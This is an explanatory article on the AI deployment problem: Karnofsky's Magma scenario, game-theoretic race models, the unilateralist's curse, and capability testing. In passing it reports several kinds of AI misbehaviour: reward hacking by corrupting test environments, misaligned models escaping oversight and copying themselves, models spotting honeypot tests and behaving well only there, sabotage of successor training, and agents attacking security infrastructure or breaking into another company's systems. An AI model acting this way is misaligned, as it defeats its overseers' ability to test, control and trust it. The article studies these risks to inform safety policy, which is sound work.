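# The AI deployment problem: how developers should decide when and how to deploy dangerous models

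## The problem Karnofsky posed

The AI deployment problem is the question of what a developer should do when it is close to building very powerful and possibly dangerous artificial intelligence, and either using the system or holding it back could end in catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist who now works on safety policy at the AI company Anthropic, described the problem under that name in 2022. He published a long analysis on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. He then distilled it for general readers in *Racing through a minefield* (2022), which appeared on his blog that December, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

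Karnofsky came to AI from charity work. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most effective ones to donors. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and became one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that he was working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on catastrophic risk.

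Karnofsky has a stake in the subject. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders, and her brother Dario, the chief executive, is his former roommate. His profile at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank where he was a visiting scholar before he joined Anthropic, disclosed that he had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. The Anthropic part is now very large. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each of them holds about 240 million shares. They have promised to give most of the money away. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, and a company the co-founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though a trust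 whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the directors.

Karnofsky's interests matter because his argument can favor companies like Anthropic. If careless developers are coming anyway, the world may be better off with careful ones near the front, and Anthropic presents itself as a careful one. He published the argument two years before he took the job, but five years after he married. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he took the view that humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible, and also that Anthropic was successfully walking a "thin line" while racing to win. Readers should discount the second judgment somewhat. His interests don't make the 2022 argument wrong, and parts of it would hurt any AI company's profits, since he asks developers to spend more on safety and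 security than the market would reward and to accept worse odds of winning. He also warned that a developer will find it easy to believe its own systems are safer than everyone else's.

### The dilemma and its premises

A developer that builds and uses powerful AI as fast as it can may cause a global catastrophe, but one that goes slowly may only be waiting for a less careful developer to cause one. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which every runner wants to be ahead, and any runner who hurries may set off a mine big enough to endanger them all. Because even a runner who stands still is exposed to the others' mistakes, he has a reason to care who is in front.

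A developer that succeeds in building a powerful and safe system also has to decide what to do about other developers, who may still be building dangerous ones.

The deployment problem differs from the better-known alignment problem, which is the technical problem of designing a powerful AI system that behaves as intended and does not form dangerous aims of its own. The deployment problem is strategic and political, and it would remain even if alignment were solved. Karnofsky asked his readers to suppose that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, so that a safe system takes only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one. He still found the situation nerve-wracking, because many different players might build systems and some would not bother with the extra 10%. He also doubted that anyone would "solve" alignment at a single moment. More capable systems bring new alignment problems,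 so developers would have to decide again whether to deploy each one.

Karnofsky started from three premises, each of which he had defended at length elsewhere. The first is that transformative AI may come soon, meaning this century. He defined it as AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and his main example was a set of systems that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology. He associated it with economic growth above 30% a year, very roughly ten times the current rate. Such a technology could bring enormous profit and power, so he expected many people to press ahead even if they thought it risky for the world.

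The second premise is that a model may be misaligned, pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) traced the danger to the way developers train models. In simplified form, a person or an automated test gives the model a thumbs up for good behaviour and a thumbs down for bad, on a wide range of tasks. But the model gets a thumbs up for whatever looks good to the judge. For example, it might write a program that corrupts the test environment so that the program seems to perform better than it does. If the judge misses the trick, training rewards it, and the model learns to look for similar ones.

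His third premise is that misalignment may be hard to detect. Developers can train away any bad behaviour they see, but this may teach the model to behave badly only where nobody can see or stop it. It is hard to predict how a model would treat people if it had power over them from how it behaves without that power. Karnofsky called this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned what his daughters were like only once he had given them his kingdom.

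The problem depends heavily on the third premise. If dangerous systems were easy to recognise, a developer could test its model, fix it or shelve it, and show the results to rivals, most of whom do not want a catastrophe either. When the evidence is ambiguous, a developer cannot be sure whether its own model is safe and has little evidence to persuade anyone else. The problem depends less on the other two premises. If transformative AI is many decades off, there is more time for research and for building institutions, but developers will eventually face the same choice. If misalignment proves a small danger, people may still use powerful AI to do great harm.

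As a simplification, Karnofsky then called companies and governments "cautious" if they take the risk of misalignment very seriously and "incautious" if they do not. He hoped that at any given time the cautious actors together would have the power to contain the others, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. The cautious actors need powerful AI of their own to do this. He thought that if they gave up developing it, the incautious actors would probably end up with the stronger systems. This reasoning is plausible, but it depends on knowing which actors are cautious enough, and he left open how to determine that.

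### Magma and the three phases

A company cannot work out what to do on a given day from general premises alone, and Karnofsky had found that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI develops would do harm under another. He therefore used a nearcast, an analysis of a future event that assumes it happens soon, in a world much like today's. He modelled the word on election forecasters' "nowcasts", which estimate who would win if the vote took place today. He judged the worlds in which AI arrives soonest worth thinking through first, because they leave the least time to think. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight.

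The company in Karnofsky's nearcast is called Magma. He took it, along with much of the scenario, from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had used it to show how the training methods of the time could lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific measures to prevent one. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. They also have between six months and two years to take special safety measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying something comparable. This extra time may come from a lead in money, talent or algorithms, or from rivals who are about as cautious as Magma. Without it, any delay would let a competitor deploy first.

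Magma faces two kinds of risk. Action risk is the risk that its own model causes a catastrophe because Magma built or deployed it. Suppose Magma builds a system to work on curing cancer but unintentionally trains it to have some other aim, which it could pursue more freely if people were unable to interfere. Karnofsky thought such a system might need only open access to the internet to cause a catastrophe. It could exploit security holes, copy itself in huge numbers and manipulate people into helping it. Inaction risk is the risk that someone else deploys a dangerous model while Magma holds back. For example, Magma's leaders might shelve the technology as too dangerous, only for a company that tests less carefully to release the equivalent two years later. Karnofsky's rule is to deploy when not deploying is the riskier course, but applying it depends on facts that Magma can hardly know.

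A model can cause harm through misalignment or misuse. Misalignment is a fault in the model itself, as with the program that corrupts its own tests. Misuse occurs when people use a model to do harm, such as by getting an obedient model to help design a weapon. Work on one problem may not help with the other, and a model that does exactly what its user asks may even be more useful to a criminal. In 2022, Karnofsky concentrated on misalignment and discussed misuse only briefly, explaining that few people had explored it.

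Deployment can be internal or external. In internal deployment, a developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code for its successor. In external deployment, customers or the public use it, as when a hospital pays for a model to summarise patient records. A company that declines to sell a model has therefore stopped only external deployment. A misaligned model could find a security flaw in the company's network during internal deployment, so action risk can begin before the public has heard of the model. Magma also has good reasons to deploy its models internally, since Karnofsky wanted it to use them for safety research.

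He divided Magma's story into three phases but warned that their boundaries could be fuzzy in practice. In Phase 1, Magma does not yet have a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, and its central task is to build one. It also has to prevent theft of its models and escape by any that are not yet aligned. It seeks deals with other companies to ease the pressure to hurry, and it shares evidence about how real the danger is and which safety methods work. The phase ends when Magma can be confident that one of its systems is very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment.

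Magma must judge when Phase 1 has ended, and the third premise implies that it may get this wrong. If it became confident too early, it would enter Phase 2 with a misaligned system and begin to deploy it widely and urgently.

If the judgement is right, Phase 2 begins with everyone else's systems still posing a danger. Magma uses its safe systems to reduce that danger, for example by having them find and patch security holes that a misaligned system would otherwise exploit, and it works with an international agency that Karnofsky invented for the scenario. It also keeps making its systems more capable, so that safe AI stays ahead of unsafe AI. He saw several ways this could fail. Safety methods that work on one generation of systems may not work on the next. Incautious developers may put in more resources and pull ahead. Attack may also be easier than defence, so that a few dangerous systems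 do catastrophic damage even if safe ones have several times their resources. Phase 2 ends when the risk of anyone, anywhere, deploying a misaligned system has fallen very low.

In Phase 3, AI systems broadly do what their users intend, and the main danger comes from users who intend harm. Karnofsky worried most that people or governments would use advanced technology to seize power and lock in their rule. He named no event that ends this phase. From there, the aim becomes a world where people are more capable and more inclined to seek the good of all.

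Magma's situation in the scenario is easier than a real developer's would probably be. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and the agency both intend to act for humanity's long-run good, that they actually do so, and that each sees the other that way. He also assumed a sudden leap from a world like today's to a transformed one, and said this was a key way in which real events would probably differ. In the more gradual alternative he sketched, a company decides for the twentieth time in a year whether to release a system slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than those already out. That choice may be harder to get right, because no single release looks like the one to stop at.

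Even under favorable assumptions, the outcome is uncertain. Two writers who later extended the scenario put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, one that would destroy humanity or its prospects for good, at 25% and 56%. They also estimated that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would change it by only about 3% and 0.4% in relative terms. Karnofsky had argued that how much effort leading developers were ready to make could be crucial. If these last estimates are anywhere near right, extra effort helps much less than he supposed, but they are personal guesses about a fictional company and cannot settle the matter.

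Karnofsky named six kinds of action for cautious actors: alignment research, assessing and demonstrating the threat, avoiding races, sharing information selectively, monitoring dangerous projects worldwide, and defensive deployment, which means promptly deploying a safe model to reduce the risk from other people's dangerous ones. He did not expect ordinary commerce to produce enough of these actions. A business needs reasonable protection against hackers, but it does not usually need to withstand a foreign state's cyberwarfare unit. Two companies that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. Shareholders could sue a standard corporation for giving up profit by holding back a dangerous model. He therefore wanted AI companies to set up governance that would let their leaders make that choice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its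 stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

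## Weighing the risk of deploying against the risk of waiting

Karnofsky says in a footnote that a developer should deploy when holding back would be riskier. To apply this rule, the developer has to know how safe its own system is, how dangerous other people's systems are, and how soon those systems will arrive.

Under this rule, a developer could knowingly run a serious risk of catastrophe, so long as the alternative was worse. Karnofsky reluctantly accepted this. He could imagine Magma taking a real chance of releasing a catastrophically misaligned system when others were about to release theirs, but only as a last resort. He wanted a high bar because anyone in that position may naturally think the world is better off if they act first.

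### A worked example

A fictional example with numbers makes the rule easier to examine. The risks in it are independent, so whether one model causes a catastrophe doesn't affect whether another does.

Suppose a developer has a model ready, and deploying it now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe (a). If the developer first spends some months on safety work, the risk falls to 4% (b). A rival is building a model with a 20% risk (c) and will deploy it sooner or later. The chance that the rival deploys while the developer waits is r. If the developer deploys first, its model may offer some protection against the rival's, for instance by finding and patching security holes. The share of the rival's risk that then remains, k, ranges from 0 (complete protection) to 1 (no protection).

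The world escapes only if neither model causes a catastrophe. If the developer deploys now, the risk is therefore

1 − (1 − a)(1 − kc).

If it waits, it may still deploy first, with a safer model. Otherwise the rival deploys first at full risk and the developer follows. The risk is then

(1 − r)[1 − (1 − b)(1 − kc)] + r[1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)].

| Share of the rival's risk that remains (k) | Risk if the developer deploys now | Risk if it waits and still deploys first | Risk if it waits and the rival deploys first | Waiting is safer when r is |
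|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 23.2% | 23.2% | at any level |
| 0.5 | 19% | 13.6% | 23.2% | below about 56% |
| 0 | 10% | 4% | 23.2% | below about 31% |

Rushing to deploy makes sense only if being first lowers the risk from others. When k is 1, the rival's model is equally dangerous whoever goes first, so the developer controls only its own risk and should take the time to reduce it. With these numbers, waiting is safer even if the rival is certain to deploy first, as long as more than about 73% of the rival's risk would remain if the developer went first instead. A developer that cites a careless competitor as a reason to hurry therefore also has to explain how its own early deployment would make that competitor's model less dangerous.

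The example also shows how a small bias can lead a developer to the wrong choice. Suppose k is 0.5 and r is 20%. Waiting carries a risk of 15.5% and deploying now carries 19%, so the developer should wait. But if it believes that its own model's risk is 5% rather than 10%, it will put the risk of deploying now at 14.5% and go ahead, even though the true risk is still 19%. Any estimate below about 6% would have led to the same mistake. Overestimating the rival's risk could also lead to it, but in this example the error would have to be much larger. A developer that judged its own model correctly would have to put the rival's risk at about 48%, instead of the true 20%, before it made the wrong choice.

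The developer may not learn of the error from experience. A gamble with a 19% chance of going badly turns out well about four times in five, and the developer may then mistake its luck for good judgement.

The example assumes that waiting makes the developer's own model safer, which need not be true. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both. In Gan's illustrative figures, a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. At that rate, the fall from 10% to 4% would take about eleven months. But slower development also means spending more months with each dangerous model. If models in use were equally dangerous at every level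 of capability, and training stronger ones added no danger, delay would increase the total risk. A developer that keeps a model from customers while its own staff use it every day should therefore include the danger from that use in the risk of waiting.

The example also treats the rival's behavior as fixed, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose the developer's early launch alarmed the rival into cutting corners, raising the rival's risk from 20% to 30%. With k at 0.5, deploying now would carry a risk of 23.5%, slightly worse than the worst outcome of waiting.

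### Races between self-interested developers

Economists and philosophers have built models in which every developer chooses its own level of caution and expects the others to do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when µ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

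A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers another team's success no better than a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one of them considers lowering its level by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth s times e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster without any benefit. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

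When µ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving enmity reduces the risk to zero with two teams and 60% with five. Better safety tests would not help these teams, because each already knows exactly how much danger it is adding and chooses to add it.

More information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and µ at 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability. If each team knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If everyone knows every team's capability, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a close rival has to be less careful to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to these patterns. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's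 capabilities than to know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding more teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

These results depend on a very simple race, in which each team chooses its safety level once and only the winner's choice matters. Being first removes all of the risk from rivals, which corresponds to k = 0 in the worked example. That is the assumption most favorable to haste, and it does not hold in Karnofsky's scenario, where Magma still has to deal with other people's dangerous systems after it has built a safe one.

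Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a steady pace. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profits, but the risk of losing them can be enough to make the firms slow down.

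The outcome depends on how large the risk is compared with the rewards of progress. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety progress. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is stable, but racing no matter what is not. In between, either can happen. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety moves at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, so firms become willing to hold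 back at lower levels of risk.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if they both kept pace with safety, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 if it races too. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a firm that expects its rival to race will still choose to race.

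Information about a rival helps sustain restraint in this model. If firms can hide their internal models until release, one can build a lead before the other notices. In part of the middle range, restraint then lasts only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite because their teams choose once and cannot react, so a team can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond to a rival's sprint benefit more from an early warning, and the prospect of a response may deter the sprint. AI developers release new models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's account is probably closer to their situation on this point.

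*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the potential catastrophe has no effect on whether developers wait. The catastrophe enters every developer's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a developer compares waiting with deploying. This holds when a developer's choice does not change the chance of catastrophe. If a rival will release something just as dangerous next week, a developer gains nothing by holding back, however terrible the result. But in the worked example, waiting cuts the developer's own risk by more than half, so the catastrophe does not cancel out, and a worse one gives a stronger reason to wait. The argument is therefore strongest for a developer that believes its rivals' models are about as dangerous as its own and about as close to release, though a developer in a hurry to deploy has a motive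 to believe this.

Developers may race even when they expect to lose by it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across a very wide range of tasks. They find that above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. They also find that dividing the same total resources among more firms raises the risk, because it shifts spending from safety to speed.

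Gan tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In the main calculation, three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest for commercial leadership, and finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest to match the assumed speed. The result is therefore a possible explanation of why companies might race that fast, but not evidence that they do.

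Self-interest may instead favor waiting if being second is not so bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race or observe a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W is much like enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Racing helps less when technological progress is hard to predict. The paper sets the safety level at 0.85 for a country that races and 1 for one that observes the moratorium. With those values, its formula implies that racing raises an even chance of winning to 82% if the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, but only to 54% if it is 1. In the second case, a government would be taking on a large danger for a very small advantage, though whether it saw the choice that way would depend on how bad it thought losing would be.

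All these models assume that players compare risks and rewards correctly, but the people in one experiment seem not to have done so. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and more immediate money, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Anyone applying Karnofsky's rule should be much more careful at 90% than at 10%. The experiment did not find the difference between risk levels that its designers had planned to test for, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not explain their choices. Their early choices, their opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind mattered more.

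This is limited evidence about AI companies, whose leaders have advisers, test results and months to think. The risk in the experiment also fell on the player who took it rather than on the whole world. But the experiment gives some support to the worry that developers will pay more attention to their rivals than to the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger disappears if nobody minds who wins (e = 0). *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why developers who cared only about the good of humanity might still make the wrong choice. In one of its examples, twenty countries are each able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature falls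 for everyone.

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more likely it is that at least one member has badly overestimated the benefits. Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so nobody should take it. Each member estimates this value with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is positive. A single member acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member acts is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of twenty.

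Nobody in this group is selfish or biased, and their average estimate is about right. Karnofsky expected developers to lean towards trusting their own systems, which would make mistakes more likely. If every member overestimated the value by half a standard deviation on average, the chance of at least one mistake among four members would be 77% by the same calculation.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, and describe several ways to do this. Members can pool their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards, and sharing it can be dangerous. Someone who cannot consult the others can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea, because their own decision makes a difference only in that case. In another of the paper's examples, actions are as likely to be good as bad. If only one person is able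 to act, they should go ahead whenever their estimate of the action's value is above zero. If two people are able to act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four are, at least 1. An AI developer that is the only one willing to release a certain kind of model therefore has evidence that it has underestimated the risk.

Developers could also defer to existing laws or hold a majority vote. If only those able to deploy could vote, the result would favor optimists, because people who thought the technology too dangerous to build would never have acquired that ability. A member might also vote while intending to deploy whatever the result.

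One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. They also concede that more deference would do harm in a group that already discourages independent action too much. The AI industry does not seem to be such a group, since its companies compete to be first.

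The curse can also work in reverse. If a plan needs everyone's cooperation, the member most pessimistic about it can make it fail. For example, an agreement among developers to wait could fail because one of them wrongly believed that waiting was dangerous.

The model only partly fits the deployment problem. Developers have money at stake as well as the common good. Their errors are probably not independent either, because they train and test their models in similar ways. If they all make the same mistake, there are fewer separate chances for one of them to go wrong, but voting will not correct the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. A developer that thinks its own model is much safer than its rival's will reject this assumption, and it may be right to. It may also reason that deferring achieves little if the rival deploys anyway.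 Developers have a much stronger reason to defer when others do too.

### How far informed estimates can differ

In the worked example, the right choice could depend on whether a developer put its own model's risk at 10% or 6%. Nobody can estimate such risks that precisely. Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann worked together and started from the same scenario, but Lifland put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at 25% and Siegmann put it at 56%. They also gave ranges for where their estimates might end up after a few months of full-time thought: 10% to 50% for Lifland, and 42% to 78% for Siegmann.

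Lifland and Siegmann differed partly because they disagreed about what a safe system is, which no test of a finished model would settle. Lifland was almost certain that Magma would eventually have to build an AI that fully shared human values. He added up four ways this might happen, giving 10% to unforeseen theoretical insights and 5% to each of the other three. Siegmann assumed it would be enough for AI systems to do what their users intend, and thought there was a 10% to 60% chance that they would do so without months of special work. If they did not, she gave Magma an even chance of having useful AI assistants to help fix the problem.

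Lifland and Siegmann based their low estimates of what doubled effort would achieve on a question they found easier to imagine, which was what would happen if half of the talent working on AI risk disappeared. Lifland expected this to reduce humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe by 3% of its size (with a range of 0.5% to 10%), and Siegmann by 0.4% (0.1% to 2%). Applied to their estimates for Magma, these reductions would raise the risk from 75% to 75.75% for Lifland and from 44% to about 44.2% for Siegmann. Lifland, who called his own figure very rough, thought that success depended mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. If so, a few months of waiting may reduce the risk by much less than the fall from 10% to 4% in the worked example.

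Lifland and Siegmann also pointed out that a company can let a competitor deploy instead, an option that a simple comparison of deploying and waiting leaves out. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of building a fully aligned system, and a less careful one has a 4% chance. They calculated that when the careful company tests its finished system, the results should lower its confidence to below 4% more than half the time. It should then prefer to let the less careful company try. They suggested that companies agree to deploy whichever company's system turns out to be the most aligned.

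## Judging how dangerous the model is, and who checks the judgment

Lifland and Siegmann were guessing about an imaginary company, but a real developer can test its model. It has to identify a way the model could cause a catastrophe, decide how capable a model would need to be to do that, and find out whether its own model is that capable. It then estimates how much risk remains with its safeguards in place, writes down its reasoning and, if it chooses, lets outsiders check it.

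### Routes to harm and capability thresholds

A developer is unlikely to find a danger it isn't looking for, so it matters which dangers it lists at the start. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 names four routes to catastrophe. People with basic technical training might use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons. A well-funded team might use one to design new weapons. A misaligned model might sabotage an organisation that relies on it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. AI that automates research might speed up a field such as weapons development enough to upset the balance of power between countries. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's usage policy prohibits them. OpenAI does have a threshold for cyberattacks, and in September 2026 it announced that one of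 its models had crossed it.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls capability thresholds "tripwires" and proposes five requirements for a usable one. It should correspond to a plausible way of harming society. The precautions it calls for should be difficult, because a developer can adopt easy ones right away. Without those precautions, the capability should carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The description should be exact enough to design a test from, and the capability should be one that might appear fairly soon.

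He thought six capabilities qualified as tripwires, at least provisionally: coaching a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, helping middling state programs build far worse ones, raising such states' hacking to the level of the best intelligence services, greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws, making professional persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research. He offered the list as a sketch, based on conversations with experts and rough estimates of damage, with no detailed public analysis to support it. He thought the case for the two hacking tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others, but less than two years later OpenAI gave its first "Critical" rating to a model for its hacking ability.

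A vague threshold lets the developer decide afterwards whether its model has crossed it. In 2024, OpenAI's threshold for weapons referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for someone with basic training, a phrase that two honest assessors could easily interpret differently. Karnofsky specified a person with a college education, a moderate amount of time and money, and no deep expertise. The model would cross the threshold if it could advise this person as well as a human expert could, giving them a substantial chance of success.

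Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research is more exact still. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if two years of normal AI progress happened in one and automation was a plausible cause. For example, if the effective computing power behind new models normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year to meet this condition. The threshold for known weapons remains less exact, since it depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people.

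### What a test can show

When Karnofsky wrote his sketch, most tests were much easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that failed them was reassuring, because a model that cannot answer questions about virology cannot coach an amateur through months of laboratory work, but passing them did not show that a model could. Karnofsky therefore wanted developers to design "limit evals", the hardest tests they could in principle run within a year or so. For example, a test might check whether a model can guide amateurs through a harmless task that is as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still pose little danger outside the laboratory, but the developer would have no practical test left that could show this, so he thought it should arguably act as if the danger were real.

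These tests measure what a model is able to do. To judge the risk of misalignment, a developer also has to predict what the model will choose to do, which is difficult because of the King Lear problem. The developer wants to know how the model would behave if it could switch off its monitoring, or copy itself to outside computers, and nobody could stop it. But giving the model that power would mean taking the risk that the developer wants to measure. Developers usually substitute a honeypot, a simulated opportunity to misbehave. However, a capable model may notice the simulation and behave well only because it suspects a test, and it would then get the same score as a model that always behaves well.

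OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a honeypot test of this kind. Agents working on a hacking test called ExploitGym had earlier broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put models in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests. Its successor, Astra, never did. This is a large improvement, but it would be weaker evidence of safety if Astra had recognised the simulation, and *Path to Astra* does not estimate how often that happened.

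Anthropic concedes in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) responded partly by arguing that the company's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. That argument weakens as models become more capable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator that uses a language model to write its summaries, METR was concerned that the model's awareness of tests could have weakened the assessment.

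In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so the change seems to have been based more on experience than on any failed test. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate AI research, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. That could make the evidence harder to trust, because assessors would have to consider whether the systems they were judging had tampered with the results.

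### The ASL-3 decision and the grey zone

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of stronger protections against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model. Its policy at the time required these protections if a model reached a threshold of dangerous capability, or if Anthropic had not determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons of the kind the protections covered.

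One of its tests shows how close the decision was. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times. But the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points either way, so even if the 25% were exact, the true ratio could have been anywhere from 2 to 3. More reassuringly, every participant made critical errors.

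Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that, more than nine months later and after a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He did not name the trial, but it was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, although he called the results "forthcoming" six days after the date on their paper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund that trial. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders on aspects of the design but did not give them authority over it.

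The trial came close to being a limit eval. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

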